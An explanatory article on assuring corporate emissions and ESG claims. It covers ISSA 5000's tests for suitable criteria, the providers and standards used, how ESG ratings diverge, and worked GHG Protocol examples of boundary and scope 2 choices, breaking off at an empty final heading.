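# Assurance of corporate emissions and ESG claims before reporting criteria matured

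## What assurance is and what it needs

In sustainability assurance, an outside firm tests what a company has published about its environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, most often its greenhouse gas emissions, and publishes a conclusion for readers of the company's report. The practice is modelled on the financial audit. Companies began to buy it in the 1990s, mostly by choice, and most of the world's largest companies now do. But financial auditors check accounts against settled accounting rules, and for most of the past three decades there was no equivalent for emissions or working conditions. Several organisations had written competing rules, and companies chose among them, added to them or wrote their own. An assurance firm could therefore follow careful procedures and still have no agreed rules to check against.

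### The parties and the elements

Suppose a brewery reports that its boilers released 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. Its managers calculated the figure, and they have an obvious interest in a low one. The investors, customers and regulators who will read it can't check the gas meters themselves. So the brewery hires a practitioner (the general word for whoever does the checking, accountant or not) to test the figure and publish the result.

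The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for this kind of work. Its *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five elements that an assurance engagement must have: a relationship among three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

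The three parties to an assurance engagement are the company responsible for the figure, the practitioner who assesses it, and the users who rely on it. Work with no outside user does not qualify as assurance, so the IAASB excludes consulting and "readiness assessments" from its standard, though companies may find them useful. The company usually hires and pays the practitioner, but the work is meant to protect the users.

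The subject matter is what actually happened, in this case the carbon dioxide that the chimneys emitted. The figure of 9,000 tonnes is a measurement of it, and the practitioner's conclusion is about that measurement. ISSA 5000, the newest international standard, applies only when someone other than the practitioner, normally the company's managers, has made the measurement.

Criteria are the rules for turning one into the other. The brewery's criteria might be to count all the natural gas burned from January to December at every site the company controls, and multiply each kilowatt-hour by 0.18 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Fifty million kilowatt-hours would then give 9,000 tonnes. The practitioner must judge that figure by the same criteria the brewery used to produce it. The criteria must also be suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable enough to support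 a conclusion.

Evidence is what the practitioner gathers to check whether the reported figure follows from the criteria. For the brewery, that means gas invoices, meter readings, a repeat of the multiplication, and questions about possible missing sites. Suppose the practitioner learns from those questions that the brewery bought a bottling plant in July, and that the plant burned four million kilowatt-hours of gas by December. If the criteria include new sites from the day of purchase, the reported 9,000 tonnes is 720 tonnes too low. This misstatement of about 7% is material if it is large enough to affect users' decisions. If the criteria exclude new sites until their first full year, 9,000 tonnes is correct. If the criteria do not cover acquisitions, the practitioner can establish exactly how much gas the plant burned and still be unable to say whether the report is right.

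The practitioner then gives users a written conclusion at one of two levels of assurance. In limited assurance, the lower level, the practitioner usually reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. In reasonable assurance, the higher level and the one used in financial audits, the practitioner gives a positive opinion that the information is right in all material respects.

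### What a tonnage covers

Most companies count their greenhouse gas emissions using the GHG Protocol, a private standard first published in 2001, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 emissions come directly from sources that the company owns or controls, such as a brewery's boilers and delivery vans. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from the fertiliser on the barley fields to the refrigerators in which shops keep the beer, and the GHG Protocol divides it into 15 categories.

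Assurance is much more common for scope 1 and scope 2 emissions than for scope 3. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the global body of the accountancy profession, reviews the reports of some 1,400 large companies every year. According to IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025), which covers reports for 2023, 99% of the companies that obtained any assurance had it for scope 1 and scope 2, while 76% of those that disclosed scope 3 emissions had them assured, up from 60% a year earlier. The 76% overstates how much of scope 3 is assured, because companies differ widely in how many of its 15 categories they report.

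### Reporting standards and assurance standards

Two kinds of standard apply to the brewery's number, and readers of sustainability reports often confuse them. A reporting standard, such as the GHG Protocol, sets out what the company should disclose and how to measure it. An assurance standard sets out how the practitioner should plan the work, gather evidence and word the conclusion. A statement at the back of a report that the practitioner followed an assurance standard therefore does not show how the company counted its tonnes. The reader has to find the reporting criteria to learn that.

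AccountAbility, a standards and advisory organisation, published a set of principles for companies in 1999 and based its AA1000 Assurance Standard on them in 2003. The 2003 edition combined principles for the reporting company with procedures for the practitioner in a single document. AccountAbility replaced it with three separate documents in 2008, and the Dutch site Duurzaam Ondernemen reported at the time that the combined document had caused confusion.

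The main assurance standards came out in this order:

| Standard | Issuer | Dates | What the practitioner can check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA1000AS | AccountAbility | 2003; revised 2008 and 2020 | Whether a company follows AccountAbility's principles, and its published data |
| ISAE 3000 | IAASB | 2003; revised 2013 | Any subject except past financial statements |
| ISO 14064-3 | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | 2006; revised 2019 | Greenhouse gas statements |
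| ISAE 3410 | IAASB | 2012 | Greenhouse gas statements |
| ISSA 5000 | IAASB | November 2024; for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 | All sustainability information |

Unlike engagements under the other standards, an AA1000AS engagement starts from the company's conduct, which the practitioner compares with four principles: inclusivity, materiality, responsiveness and impact. The standard does not fix the subject matter in advance, so practitioners also use it on reports that companies prepared under quite different reporting standards, as the Impact Management Platform's *AA1000 Assurance Standard* notes.

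ISAE 3000 has even less content of its own, with no rules about carbon or wages. The practitioner brings the procedure and someone else supplies the criteria. The company itself may supply them, provided they are suitable. This allowed assurance to develop ahead of reporting standards. From 2003 an accountant could issue a conclusion under an international standard on almost any figure a company published, but comparable common standards for the figures themselves, from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) and the European Union, arrived only in 2023. There was a similar gap in the Netherlands. In *The CSRD*, a study of listed Dutch companies, Kamp-Roelands notes that the Dutch accountants' body has had a dedicated standard for sustainability assurance since 2007, but the EU directive named in the title first applied to reports for 2024.

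In IFAC's data for 2023, audit firms applied standards from accounting and audit bodies in 99% of their engagements, while 92% of the companies that reported used more than one reporting standard or framework.

The claim that assurance matured first fits accountants much better than their competitors. An article in the Journal of Accountancy, written after the 2008 revision of AA1000AS, described many verifications that did not formally comply with any one standardised approach. Mature procedures did not make engagements alike either. Kamp-Roelands cites research going back to 1996 that found persistent variation in what practitioners checked, the criteria they used and even the readers to whom they addressed the report.

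ISSA 5000 should narrow some of that. It absorbs ISAE 3410, which the IAASB plans to withdraw when the new standard takes effect, and leaves ISAE 3000 for subjects other than sustainability. For companies whose financial year follows the calendar, it will normally first apply to the report for 2027. Some countries have moved sooner, including Australia, whose version has applied since January 2025. In September 2026 the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. Nearly all the assurance reports published so far for companies in most of the world therefore rest on the older standards in the table.

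### Who does the work

Accountants compete for this work with other kinds of firm, and in some countries they do less than half of it. Where assurance is compulsory, the law can restrict who provides it. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), auditors do the work unless a member state chooses to admit other accredited providers. Kamp-Roelands reports that the Dutch government's draft law did not admit them. IFAC's *A Deep Dive into Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023) examined 913 assurance reports on 2021 data. Fourteen accountancy firms signed 516 of them. Eighty other providers, mainly certification bodies (178 reports), consultancies (130) and engineering firms (66), signed the other 397.

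Accountancy firms and other providers tend to use different standards. The accountancy firms applied ISAE 3000 in 95% of their engagements and ISAE 3410 in about a fifth, sometimes both together. The other providers used ISO 14064 in 46% of theirs, ISAE 3000 in 38% and AA1000 in 24%. The accountancy firms' engagements also tended to cover more topics. Four-fifths covered at least three of IFAC's four topics (greenhouse gases, other environmental matters, social matters and governance), whereas 58% of the other providers' engagements covered only one, typically greenhouse gases.

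A practitioner may not claim compliance with ISAE 3000 without meeting all of its requirements. IFAC researchers found that when accountancy firms cited the standard, 98% of their reports said the work was done "in accordance with" it, compared with 53% of other providers' reports. The rest used looser phrases such as "based on" or "with reference to", which commit the signer to much less. However, IFAC's own members compete with these providers for the work. The count also measures what reports disclose, not how good the checks were, and an engineer may be better than an accountant at checking a gas meter.

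Audit firms signed 63% of the assurance reports in IFAC's sample for 2019, 55% for 2023 and, according to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), 59% for 2024. In the United States, their share rose from 11% for 2019 to 32% for 2024, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain*. These are shares of reports, and other providers tend to write several for one client (an average of 2.5 per company in South Korea in 2023), so the accountants' share of clients is probably higher. The IAASB lets non-accountants use ISSA 5000 if they follow the international ethics code for accountants and the IAASB's standard on quality management, or rules at least as demanding.

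### How far the practice has spread

The longest record of growth in assurance comes from KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, which also sells assurance. It has surveyed companies' sustainability reports since 1993 and has counted assurance reports since 2005. The latest edition, *The move to mandatory reporting* (2024), covers the G250, the world's 250 largest companies by revenue, and the N100, the 100 largest companies in each of 58 countries and territories. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of companies publishing an assurance report rose from 30% to 69% in the G250 and from 33% to 54% in the N100.

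Both 2024 percentages exclude companies that publish nothing on sustainability. In the N100, 2,489 of the 4,581 companies that report had assurance, but that is only 43% of the full 5,800. The samples also change between editions. France, where 89% of companies had assurance in 2022, was not in the 2024 survey, so the rise in the N100 figure from 47% in 2022 probably understates the growth in the countries that remained. Rates also vary by country, from 99% of companies in Taiwan to 8% in the United Arab Emirates.

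Most of this growth was voluntary, although France, Italy and Spain had required assurance in national law before the EU did so for all its members. That is now changing. In IFAC's sample, the share of reporting companies with some assurance rose from 51% for 2019 to 73% for 2023 and 75% for 2024. According to *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026), the study attributes much of the increase from 2023 to 2024 to new legal requirements in Turkey and India. In the United States, where federal law still does not require assurance, the Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A Releases 15th Edition of Sustainability Reporting Trends* (2026) found that fewer large companies reported for 2025 than for 2024, but a larger share of those that did obtained assurance.

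IFAC counts a company as having assurance if the practitioner looked at any sustainability figure, even a single greenhouse gas number, so none of these percentages measures how much of a report the practitioner checked.

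## Deciding whether the criteria are good enough

Before taking a job, the practitioner has to judge whether the company's criteria are suitable. Under the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), suitable criteria are one of several preconditions, along with a realistic prospect of finding the evidence and a scope that will not mislead users. If a precondition is missing and the company cannot fix it, the practitioner must normally decline. ISSA 5000 and the older ISAE 3000 use the same five tests of suitability.

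At this stage the practitioner knows the company mainly through conversations with its managers. The practitioner has to establish whether criteria exist for everything the company wants assured, who wrote them, whether they have the five characteristics, and how readers will get them. The practitioner examines the criteria more closely once the work has begun.

### The five characteristics

Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. A retailer might report that customers rate its reputation at 8 out of 10. Investors might care about the score, but it would mean very little if it came from 40 survey replies at a single shop. The IAASB's implementation guide uses a similar case to show that criteria may not be relevant if they let the retailer publish the score without describing the survey. A large uncertainty does not disqualify a figure as long as the criteria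 require the company to disclose the uncertainty.

Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably change a user's decision, including the boundary of what the company counts. For example, a manufacturer might report for a year on the green energy used in its own factories, under criteria that define green energy and list the factories. If it then claims that "our factories and major suppliers run on 60% green energy", those criteria are incomplete, because they do not specify which suppliers are major or which of their sites to count.

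Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The claim "All our packaging is environmentally friendly" fails this test because one practitioner might look at recycled content, another at whether the material decomposes and another at the emissions from making it. An estimate can pass, as in the IAASB's example of a company that works out its market share from its own sales and its competitors' accounts. The result is never exact, but the method can be precise enough to be useful if the company publishes its assumptions and data sources.

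Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. Criteria are not neutral if they allow a company to ask its staff thirty questions and publish only the most flattering answer, such as "Nine in ten of our staff are proud to work here." Bias can also enter through the choice of topics. The IAASB describes a mining company that reports on its alignment with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals but omits some of them, including the goal on life below water. A practitioner who does not know that mines can contaminate water may not question the omission.

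The fifth characteristic, understandability, is about whether users can find the main points and see how they affect a decision. Suppose a company announces that its "sustainability index" rose from 71 to 78. The index combines thirty indicators, and the company has scattered the explanation over several web pages. Even if two practitioners both calculated 78, readers would still not know whether emissions had fallen or injuries had risen.

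Practitioners use professional judgement to decide how much each characteristic matters in a given engagement. But they cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by offering limited instead of reasonable assurance, because a claim too vague for a positive opinion is also too vague for them to conclude that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the claim is misstated.

Users must also be able to see the criteria. The company can cite a published standard and its version, or print its own criteria in the report. It can leave them unstated only where everybody knows them, as with measuring time in hours and minutes. A company that reports a score of 82 on its own "responsible sourcing scale" and keeps the scale confidential fails this test, however good the scale is.

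### Recognised criteria and company-written criteria

The practitioner can often skip most of this assessment. If the criteria come from law, or from a recognised organisation that follows a transparent due process, the practitioner may presume that they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Due process here means deliberating openly and considering the views of many kinds of stakeholder. The presumption makes sense because much of what the practitioner would test has already been addressed through that process. Users have had a chance to ask for what they need, and no single company has controlled the wording.

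ISAE 3000 already contained a similar presumption. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for the EU states that the IAASB included the presumption in the new standard "in direct response to EU concerns", and confirms that the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) qualify as suitable criteria. The IAASB's separate *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for a general audience names IFRS S1 and S2, the ISSB's standards for investors, as suitable criteria too.

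The presumption does not cover methods from academic journals, scoring systems sold by consultancies, or frameworks that a group drafted in private. These may be suitable, but the practitioner has to test them. The same applies when a company combines parts of several recognised frameworks, because managers can choose the parts that favour them. If a company alters a recognised standard so that it departs from common practice in its sector, the IAASB treats the change as a possible sign of bias.

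A recognised standard is presumed suitable even if it allows several ways to measure the same thing and they give different results, as the GHG Protocol does. Figures reported under such a standard may therefore not be comparable.

Criteria that a company develops itself are not presumed suitable. Companies have good reasons for writing their own, such as working in a specialised industry that no framework covers or finding the framework too vague to apply on its own. The practitioner asks managers why they needed their own criteria, how they developed them and whether they found out what users wanted to know, then tests the criteria against each of the five characteristics. Criteria are more likely to be relevant if they came from a rigorous process with direct input from users and the board.

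The company may refine its criteria from year to year if it has a good reason and discloses the change. As the criteria mature, the IAASB expects a stronger justification, including an acknowledgement from users that the criteria suit their purposes. A series of changes that all make the results look better is a warning sign.

### When the criteria fail

The practitioner first takes the problem to the company. The most thorough remedy is for the company to complete its criteria and publish them, but it has to make the decisions itself. Ethics rules bar practitioners from taking over the selection or development of criteria they will later apply. They may write down criteria the company has already settled but never documented, and may give advice if managers make the final judgements. Some companies buy a separate readiness assessment first, which can threaten the practitioner's independence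 if the same firm also does the assurance.

Another remedy is to narrow the scope to the disclosures for which the criteria are suitable. In one of the IAASB's examples, a water company has had many complaints about its drinking water, and the regulator is investigating its wastewater. The company asks for assurance on those two subjects only, because it wants to improve its data there first. The narrow scope may be acceptable, since readers are likely to care most about those figures. The IAASB is concerned, however, about a company that has the good news assured and leaves out the targets it missed. Once the work has begun, avoiding a qualified conclusion is not an acceptable reason for removing a figure from the scope.

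A claim outside the scope can stay in the report if the company clearly labels it as unassured. The practitioner must still read it and consider whether it conflicts with the assured information.

If neither remedy works, the practitioner declines the engagement unless the law requires accepting it, as can happen with public bodies. In that case, the assurance report must not mention ISSA 5000. A practitioner who discovers the flaw only after accepting has to consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion (the information as a whole is wrong or misleading) or a disclaimer (no conclusion).

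### Two claims put to the test

The brewery reported, "We emitted 9,000 tonnes in scope 1 under the GHG Protocol." The subject is identifiable because scope 1 has a widely accepted definition and established measurement methods. The criteria come from a recognised outside source, so the practitioner can start by presuming that they are suitable.

Checking the Protocol against the five characteristics reveals no problems. Emissions figures are relevant because investors and customers use them. The Protocol is complete because it covers every source that the company owns or controls, and requires the company to disclose and justify exclusions. It is reliable because two practitioners with the same gas invoices and conversion factor would arrive at about the same figure. It is neutral because it counts a bad year in the same way as a good one, and understandable because the unit is familiar.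 Anyone can download it for free.

The practitioner still has some questions to ask before accepting the engagement, but if the answers are satisfactory, this is ordinary work. The report should disclose how the brewery decided which sites it controls and which conversion factors it used, because "under the GHG Protocol" does not specify either. If the brewery left out leaks from its refrigeration equipment and did not disclose this, it has departed from the Protocol. If nearly all of its emissions are in scope 3, the practitioner should ask whether assurance on scope 1 alone would mislead readers.

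"Our strategy is aligned with net zero" is much harder to assure. Net zero usually means cutting emissions until whatever remains is balanced by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The brewery has not said whose emissions it means, which scopes, by what date, or how much it may offset by paying for cuts elsewhere. "Aligned" could mean that the board approves of the goal or that the company has budgeted for reaching it. Because the claim comes with no criteria, an assurance provider cannot yet test it.

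The same climate plan could pass or fail depending on the criteria chosen. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit body that approves companies' climate targets, published a net-zero standard in 2021. It requires most companies to cut emissions across all three scopes by about 90% by 2050, and lets them count removals only against the remainder. A brewery that planned to halve its emissions and buy offsets for the other half would fail that standard, but would pass one it had written itself to allow unlimited offsets.

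If the brewery adopts and publishes detailed criteria, the practitioner can check whether the plan meets them. The conclusion will cover less than a reader might think because, as the IAASB states, practitioners cannot determine whether a company will achieve what it forecasts. They can look for evidence that managers intend to follow the strategy, that the company has the means to do so, and that its assumptions are reasonable. The criteria have to cover those assumptions and their uncertainty.

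The practitioner might prefer a claim that is easier to check: "In March the board adopted a target of halving scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2019 and 2030, and by December they had fallen by 18%." The first half can be checked against board minutes, and the second is a historical measurement. If the brewery insists on the original sentence without criteria, it can print it as unassured information. A bolder version, such as "our strategy is helping to limit global warming", may be impossible to assure. In the IAASB's view, one company's effect on global temperature might not be identifiable, because there are so many other causes.

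### A crowded field of benchmarks

For most of the past three decades there was no shortage of published benchmarks, but they had different purposes. These were the main sources of criteria besides the GHG Protocol:

| Source | Origin | Main readers | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | First guidelines in 2000 | Anyone the company affects | Its impacts on the economy, the environment and people |
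| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Full set of standards in 2018 | Investors | Issues likely to affect finances, with separate standards for 77 industries |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | Recommendations in 2017 | Investors, lenders and insurers | Climate governance, strategy, risk management, metrics and targets |
| CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project | Founded in 2000 | Investors and large customers | Answers to a questionnaire, which CDP then scores |
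| In-house criteria | Varies | The company decides | Whatever the company defines |

These sources are not interchangeable. The TCFD recommended topics for disclosure but gave companies wide freedom in how to write about them, so "in line with the TCFD" described a report's contents more than any method of calculation. A CDP score is an outside grade of a company's answers to CDP's questionnaire. GRI and SASB both specify metrics, but for different readers. A mine's serious effects on a nearby village belong in a GRI report whether or not they could plausibly affect the mine's finances, but in a SASB report only if they could.

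Standards that covered the same topic could still produce different numbers. GRI lets a company state its injury rate per 200,000 or per million hours worked, while SASB uses 200,000. Ten injuries in two million hours is therefore a rate of 1 or 5. Both are correct, but a reader who overlooks the denominator will think one company is five times as dangerous as another with the same record. Most large companies used more than one standard or framework at once, so practitioners often faced a mixture that they could not presume to be suitable.

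The related business of ESG ratings provides evidence of how much the choice of criteria matters. Rating agencies grade companies for investors, each using its own method. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Agreement was highest on environmental matters (0.53) and lower on social matters (0.42) and governance (0.30). Credit ratings, which all estimate the likelihood of default, correlate at 0.99.

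The researchers then looked for the cause. They sorted the agencies' 709 separate indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices or lobbying. For each agency they averaged the indicators within each category and estimated how much every category counted towards the final rating. This reconstruction reproduced the original ratings closely, with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

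- Scope, where one agency covers a topic such as lobbying and another does not, accounted for 38%.
- Measurement, where agencies judge the same topic by different indicators, accounted for 56%. For labour practices, one might use staff turnover and another the number of court cases.
- Weight, where agencies differ over how much a topic matters, accounted for 6%.

The agencies' general impressions of companies also contributed. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers allowed for differences between companies and between categories.

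The split depends partly on how the researchers grouped the indicators, since most agencies do not share their raw data. If they had compared only identical indicators, there would have been no overlap, and all the disagreement would have counted as a difference in scope. But they got consistent results when they regrouped the indicators using SASB's categories, and very similar results with data for 2017.

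Rating agencies do not give assurance, and an investor may reasonably want several opinions. For a practitioner, the useful finding is that differences in measurement account for 56% of the divergence between ESG ratings. People who agree that a company should report on its labour practices can still measure quite different things, so a claim such as "our labour practices are strong" needs a specified indicator and method before anyone can check it.

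Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against a single standard rating because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how people interpret them may hinder innovation. Separating disclosure from interpretation is also sensible in assurance, where a practitioner has to confirm a tonnage or an injury rate without judging how good the company is.

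### A yardstick the company wrote itself

The main objection to entity-developed criteria is that the company writes the standard it is judged against. Suppose the brewery reports that "94% of our barley is sustainable", and defines sustainable barley as barley from farmers who have signed its code of conduct. The practitioner counts the signatures and finds that 94% is right. A rival counts only barley from farms that an outside body has inspected and certified, and reports 35%. Both figures could be accurate under their own criteria, even though the brewery's looks far better.

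Defenders can answer that the brewery has to publish its definition, so readers can see that "sustainable" means only that the farmer has signed the brewery's code, and can give the figure less weight. The practitioner must also judge whether the definition is biased, and one factor the IAASB lists is whether the company wrote the criteria itself. If other brewers rely on outside certification, the practitioner has grounds to object. The brewery would then have to change the definition, call the figure something plainer, such as "barley from farmers who have signed our code", or leave it out of the assurance.

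Disclosing the criteria is a good answer to the charge of concealment. It also lets companies report on subjects that no standard-setter has reached, and lets better measures develop before anyone fixes them in a rule. For narrow claims with a natural unit, such as litres of water per litre of beer, disclosure is almost enough, because readers can easily grasp the definition and an expert can often recalculate the figure using a different one.

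The case for relying on a published definition is weaker for words like "sustainable", "responsible" or "aligned". Publishing a definition helps only the people who read it, and the brewery can repeat the 94% in advertisements and investor presentations without the definition. Publication also does not make the 94% comparable with its rival's 35%.

The neutrality test depends on the judgement of a firm that the company usually pays. The IAASB requires practitioners to evaluate neutrality, but says only that they "may consider" the specific warning signs. A practitioner who declines an engagement publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how often the test stops a claim, or whether the company then found a more accommodating firm.

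The test also works best where common practice exists. A practitioner can recognise the brewery's definition as self-serving by looking at what other brewers do. That comparison is not possible in a new field where every company has its own definition, as with AI developers' safety frameworks today, yet these are the fields where companies most need to write their own criteria. The practitioner can still reject a plainly lopsided definition there, but has little basis for rejecting one that only somewhat favours the company.

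## Measuring emissions when the rules leave choices

A company that adopts a recognised standard still has to make choices that change its reported emissions. According to the Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026), a US appeals court noted in November 2026 that about 82% of S&P 500 companies already used the GHG Protocol's methods to report scope 1 and 2 emissions. The Protocol lets companies decide which operations to include and how to count emissions from electricity, and these choices can almost double the total for the same plants in the same year.

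### Quantity times factor

A hypothetical manufacturer of gas boilers owns several plants outright. In one year, the plants burn 200,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of natural gas. Burning one MWh releases about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the plants emit about 36,000 tonnes.

Every entry in a company's emissions inventory comes from a similar multiplication. The company measures an activity, such as fuel burned or kilometres flown, and multiplies it by an emission factor, the emissions from one unit of that activity. Glenk (2025), in *Corporate Carbon Accounting*, writes the total for a scope as a sum:

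CEₛ = Σ qᵢ × eᵢ

Here qᵢ is the quantity of activity at source i, eᵢ is the factor for that source, and the sum covers every source the company places in scope s. The factors convert other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a leak of 10 tonnes enters the inventory as roughly 280.

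The inputs for scope 1 are usually good. The Protocol recommends physical quantities from the company's own records, and governments publish factors for common fuels. Mistakes still happen, particularly because most companies collect their data with spreadsheets and surveys. For example, engineers measure the energy in gas either with or without the heat that escapes as steam in the exhaust, and the measure without that heat needs a factor of about 0.20. If the manufacturer applied 0.20 to the measure that includes the heat, it would report 40,000 tonnes, which would be wrong under any reading of the rules.

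### Which operations belong to the company

The manufacturer also owns 40% of a joint venture, a foundry that emitted 20,000 tonnes and bought no electricity. The manufacturer runs the foundry day to day. The other partner owns 60%, sets the budget and includes the venture in its consolidated accounts. The Protocol offers three ways to decide how much of the foundry belongs in the manufacturer's inventory:

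- Under equity share, a company counts each operation in proportion to its ownership. The manufacturer adds 40% of 20,000 tonnes, or 8,000, and reports 44,000 tonnes in scope 1.
- Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from the rest. The other partner has that power over the foundry, so the manufacturer reports 36,000 tonnes.
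- Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies. The manufacturer has that authority at the foundry and reports 56,000 tonnes.

The financial control approach produces an inventory that covers roughly the same businesses as the accounts investors read. Operational control assigns emissions to the firm that can change how a plant runs. Equity share divides emissions according to the owners' economic interest. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP in 2023 used equity share.

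Emissions outside a company's boundary may still appear in its scope 3. Deloitte's *Control Approach* describes a similar venture, in which a partner without financial control reports none of the emissions under scope 1 or 2 and considers its share under the investments category of scope 3. The manufacturer's 8,000 tonnes would move to that category if it reports scope 3, which the Protocol's main standard leaves optional.

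The partner also chooses its own approach. If it uses financial control while the manufacturer uses operational control, both companies report the foundry's full 20,000 tonnes in scope 1. If they swap approaches, neither reports any of it in scope 1. The Protocol allows both outcomes.

### Two figures for the same electricity

The manufacturer bought 100,000 MWh of electricity for its plants. Since 2015 the Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance has required two calculations of the emissions from purchased electricity wherever companies can buy power under contracts that specify its source.

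The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that serves the plants. At 0.30 tonnes per MWh, emissions from the manufacturer's electricity purchases come to 30,000 tonnes.

The market-based method bases emissions on what the company paid for. Generators of renewable power can sell certificates, each representing one MWh, separately from the electricity itself. The manufacturer bought certificates from solar farms for 80,000 MWh and counts that power as zero emissions. For the other 20,000 MWh it uses the residual mix, the average emission rate of power that no customer has claimed. This rate is higher than the grid average because it excludes the claimed power. If a quarter of the grid's power is carbon-free and customers have claimed all of it, the remaining three-quarters must emit 0.40 tonnes per MWh for the grid average to be 0.30. The manufacturer reports 20,000 ×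 0.40, or 8,000 tonnes.

Under the 2015 rules, certificates should match consumption in time "as close as possible", and companies commonly match them over a whole year, so solar power generated in June can cover a night shift in December. Supporters of the current method say it records which power a company chose to buy and was never meant to trace electrons.

Combining the two decisions gives six possible totals for scopes 1 and 2, in tonnes:

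| Boundary | Scope 1 | With location-based scope 2 (30,000) | With market-based scope 2 (8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 44,000 | 74,000 | 52,000 |
| Financial control | 36,000 | 66,000 | 44,000 |
| Operational control | 56,000 | 86,000 | 64,000 |

The highest total, 86,000 tonnes, is nearly twice the lowest, 44,000, although the gas, the foundry and the electricity are the same in every cell.

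Readers can see the effect of the scope 2 choice more easily than the effect of the boundary choice. The company must publish both scope 2 figures, so anyone who reads the full report can compare 30,000 with 8,000, even if the company's advertising mentions only the smaller one. But it calculates scope 1 under a single boundary, and although it has to name the approach it chose and outline the boundary, it need not show what the other approaches would have produced. A reader who learns that the manufacturer used financial control still can't tell that 20,000 tonnes came from a foundry it runs.

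### Fifteen categories of estimates

Scope 3 has eight upstream categories, which mostly concern what the company buys, and seven downstream ones, which mostly concern what it sells:

| Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | 9. Transport and distribution |
| 2. Capital goods | 10. Processing of sold products |
| 3. Fuel and energy activities outside scopes 1 and 2 | 11. Use of sold products |
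| 4. Transport and distribution | 12. End-of-life treatment of sold products |
| 5. Waste from operations | 13. Leased assets (company as landlord) |
| 6. Business travel | 14. Franchises |
| 7. Employee commuting | 15. Investments |
| 8. Leased assets (company as tenant) | |

The Protocol recommends using data from the suppliers and customers who caused the emissions. Few companies can collect such data from several tiers of suppliers, so the Protocol also accepts estimates based on industry averages, including rough ones that measure activity by the amount of money spent.

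The estimate depends heavily on the method. Suppose the manufacturer spends €8 million on 10,000 tonnes of steel. With an average factor of 2.5 kilograms of emissions per euro, the estimate is 20,000 tonnes. If the price of steel rises by a quarter the next year, the estimate for the same amount of steel rises to 25,000 tonnes. If the company then learns that its supplier melts scrap in electric furnaces and emits 0.6 tonnes per tonne of steel, the estimate drops to 6,000 tonnes, even though the furnaces have stayed the same throughout.

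Some categories also depend on forecasts. Category 11 includes emissions from the gas that this year's boilers will burn until their owners scrap them. If the manufacturer sells 100,000 boilers and each burns 12 MWh a year, the boilers will emit 216,000 tonnes annually. An engineer could defend an assumed life of ten years, which gives 2.16 million tonnes, or fifteen years, which gives 3.24 million. The difference is more than twelve times the highest total that the manufacturer could report for scopes 1 and 2.

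Glenk criticises the Protocol for not distinguishing actual from estimated emissions, or past from future ones, so that companies add them together. Firms along a value chain also count the same emissions more than once. For example, a boiler maker and a gas supplier both include emissions from gas burned in homes in their scope 3 totals. This overlap doesn't matter if each company only wants to find its own largest sources, but it means companies' totals can't be added together. Comparisons between companies are weak too. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) warns investors that two companies in the same sector can report different totals despite having similar operations.

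### Comparing with an earlier year

Most climate targets promise a percentage cut from a base year. When a company buys or sells a business, its current emissions are no longer comparable with those of the base year, so the Protocol requires the company to recalculate its earlier figures if the change is significant.

For example, the manufacturer's scope 1 emissions under financial control might have been 45,000 tonnes in its base year, of which 9,000 came from a plant it has since sold. A direct comparison with this year's 36,000 tonnes would show a fall of 20%. The sale only changed who owns the plant, so the manufacturer has to take the 9,000 tonnes out of the base year as well, and its emissions then show no change.

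The company sets the threshold for a "significant" change and discloses it. The sold plant accounted for 20% of base-year emissions, which would trigger recalculation under a threshold of 5% or 10%, but not 25%. The Protocol treats closing a plant, unlike selling one, as ordinary growth or decline. Had the manufacturer shut the plant, the 20% fall would have remained in its figures, even if a competitor had taken over the plant's customers and emitted just as much to supply them.

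A change of method also calls for recalculation if its effect is significant. The manufacturer could not switch from operational control to financial control from one year to the next and present the drop from 56,000 to 36,000 tonnes as progress.

### What a practitioner can and cannot check

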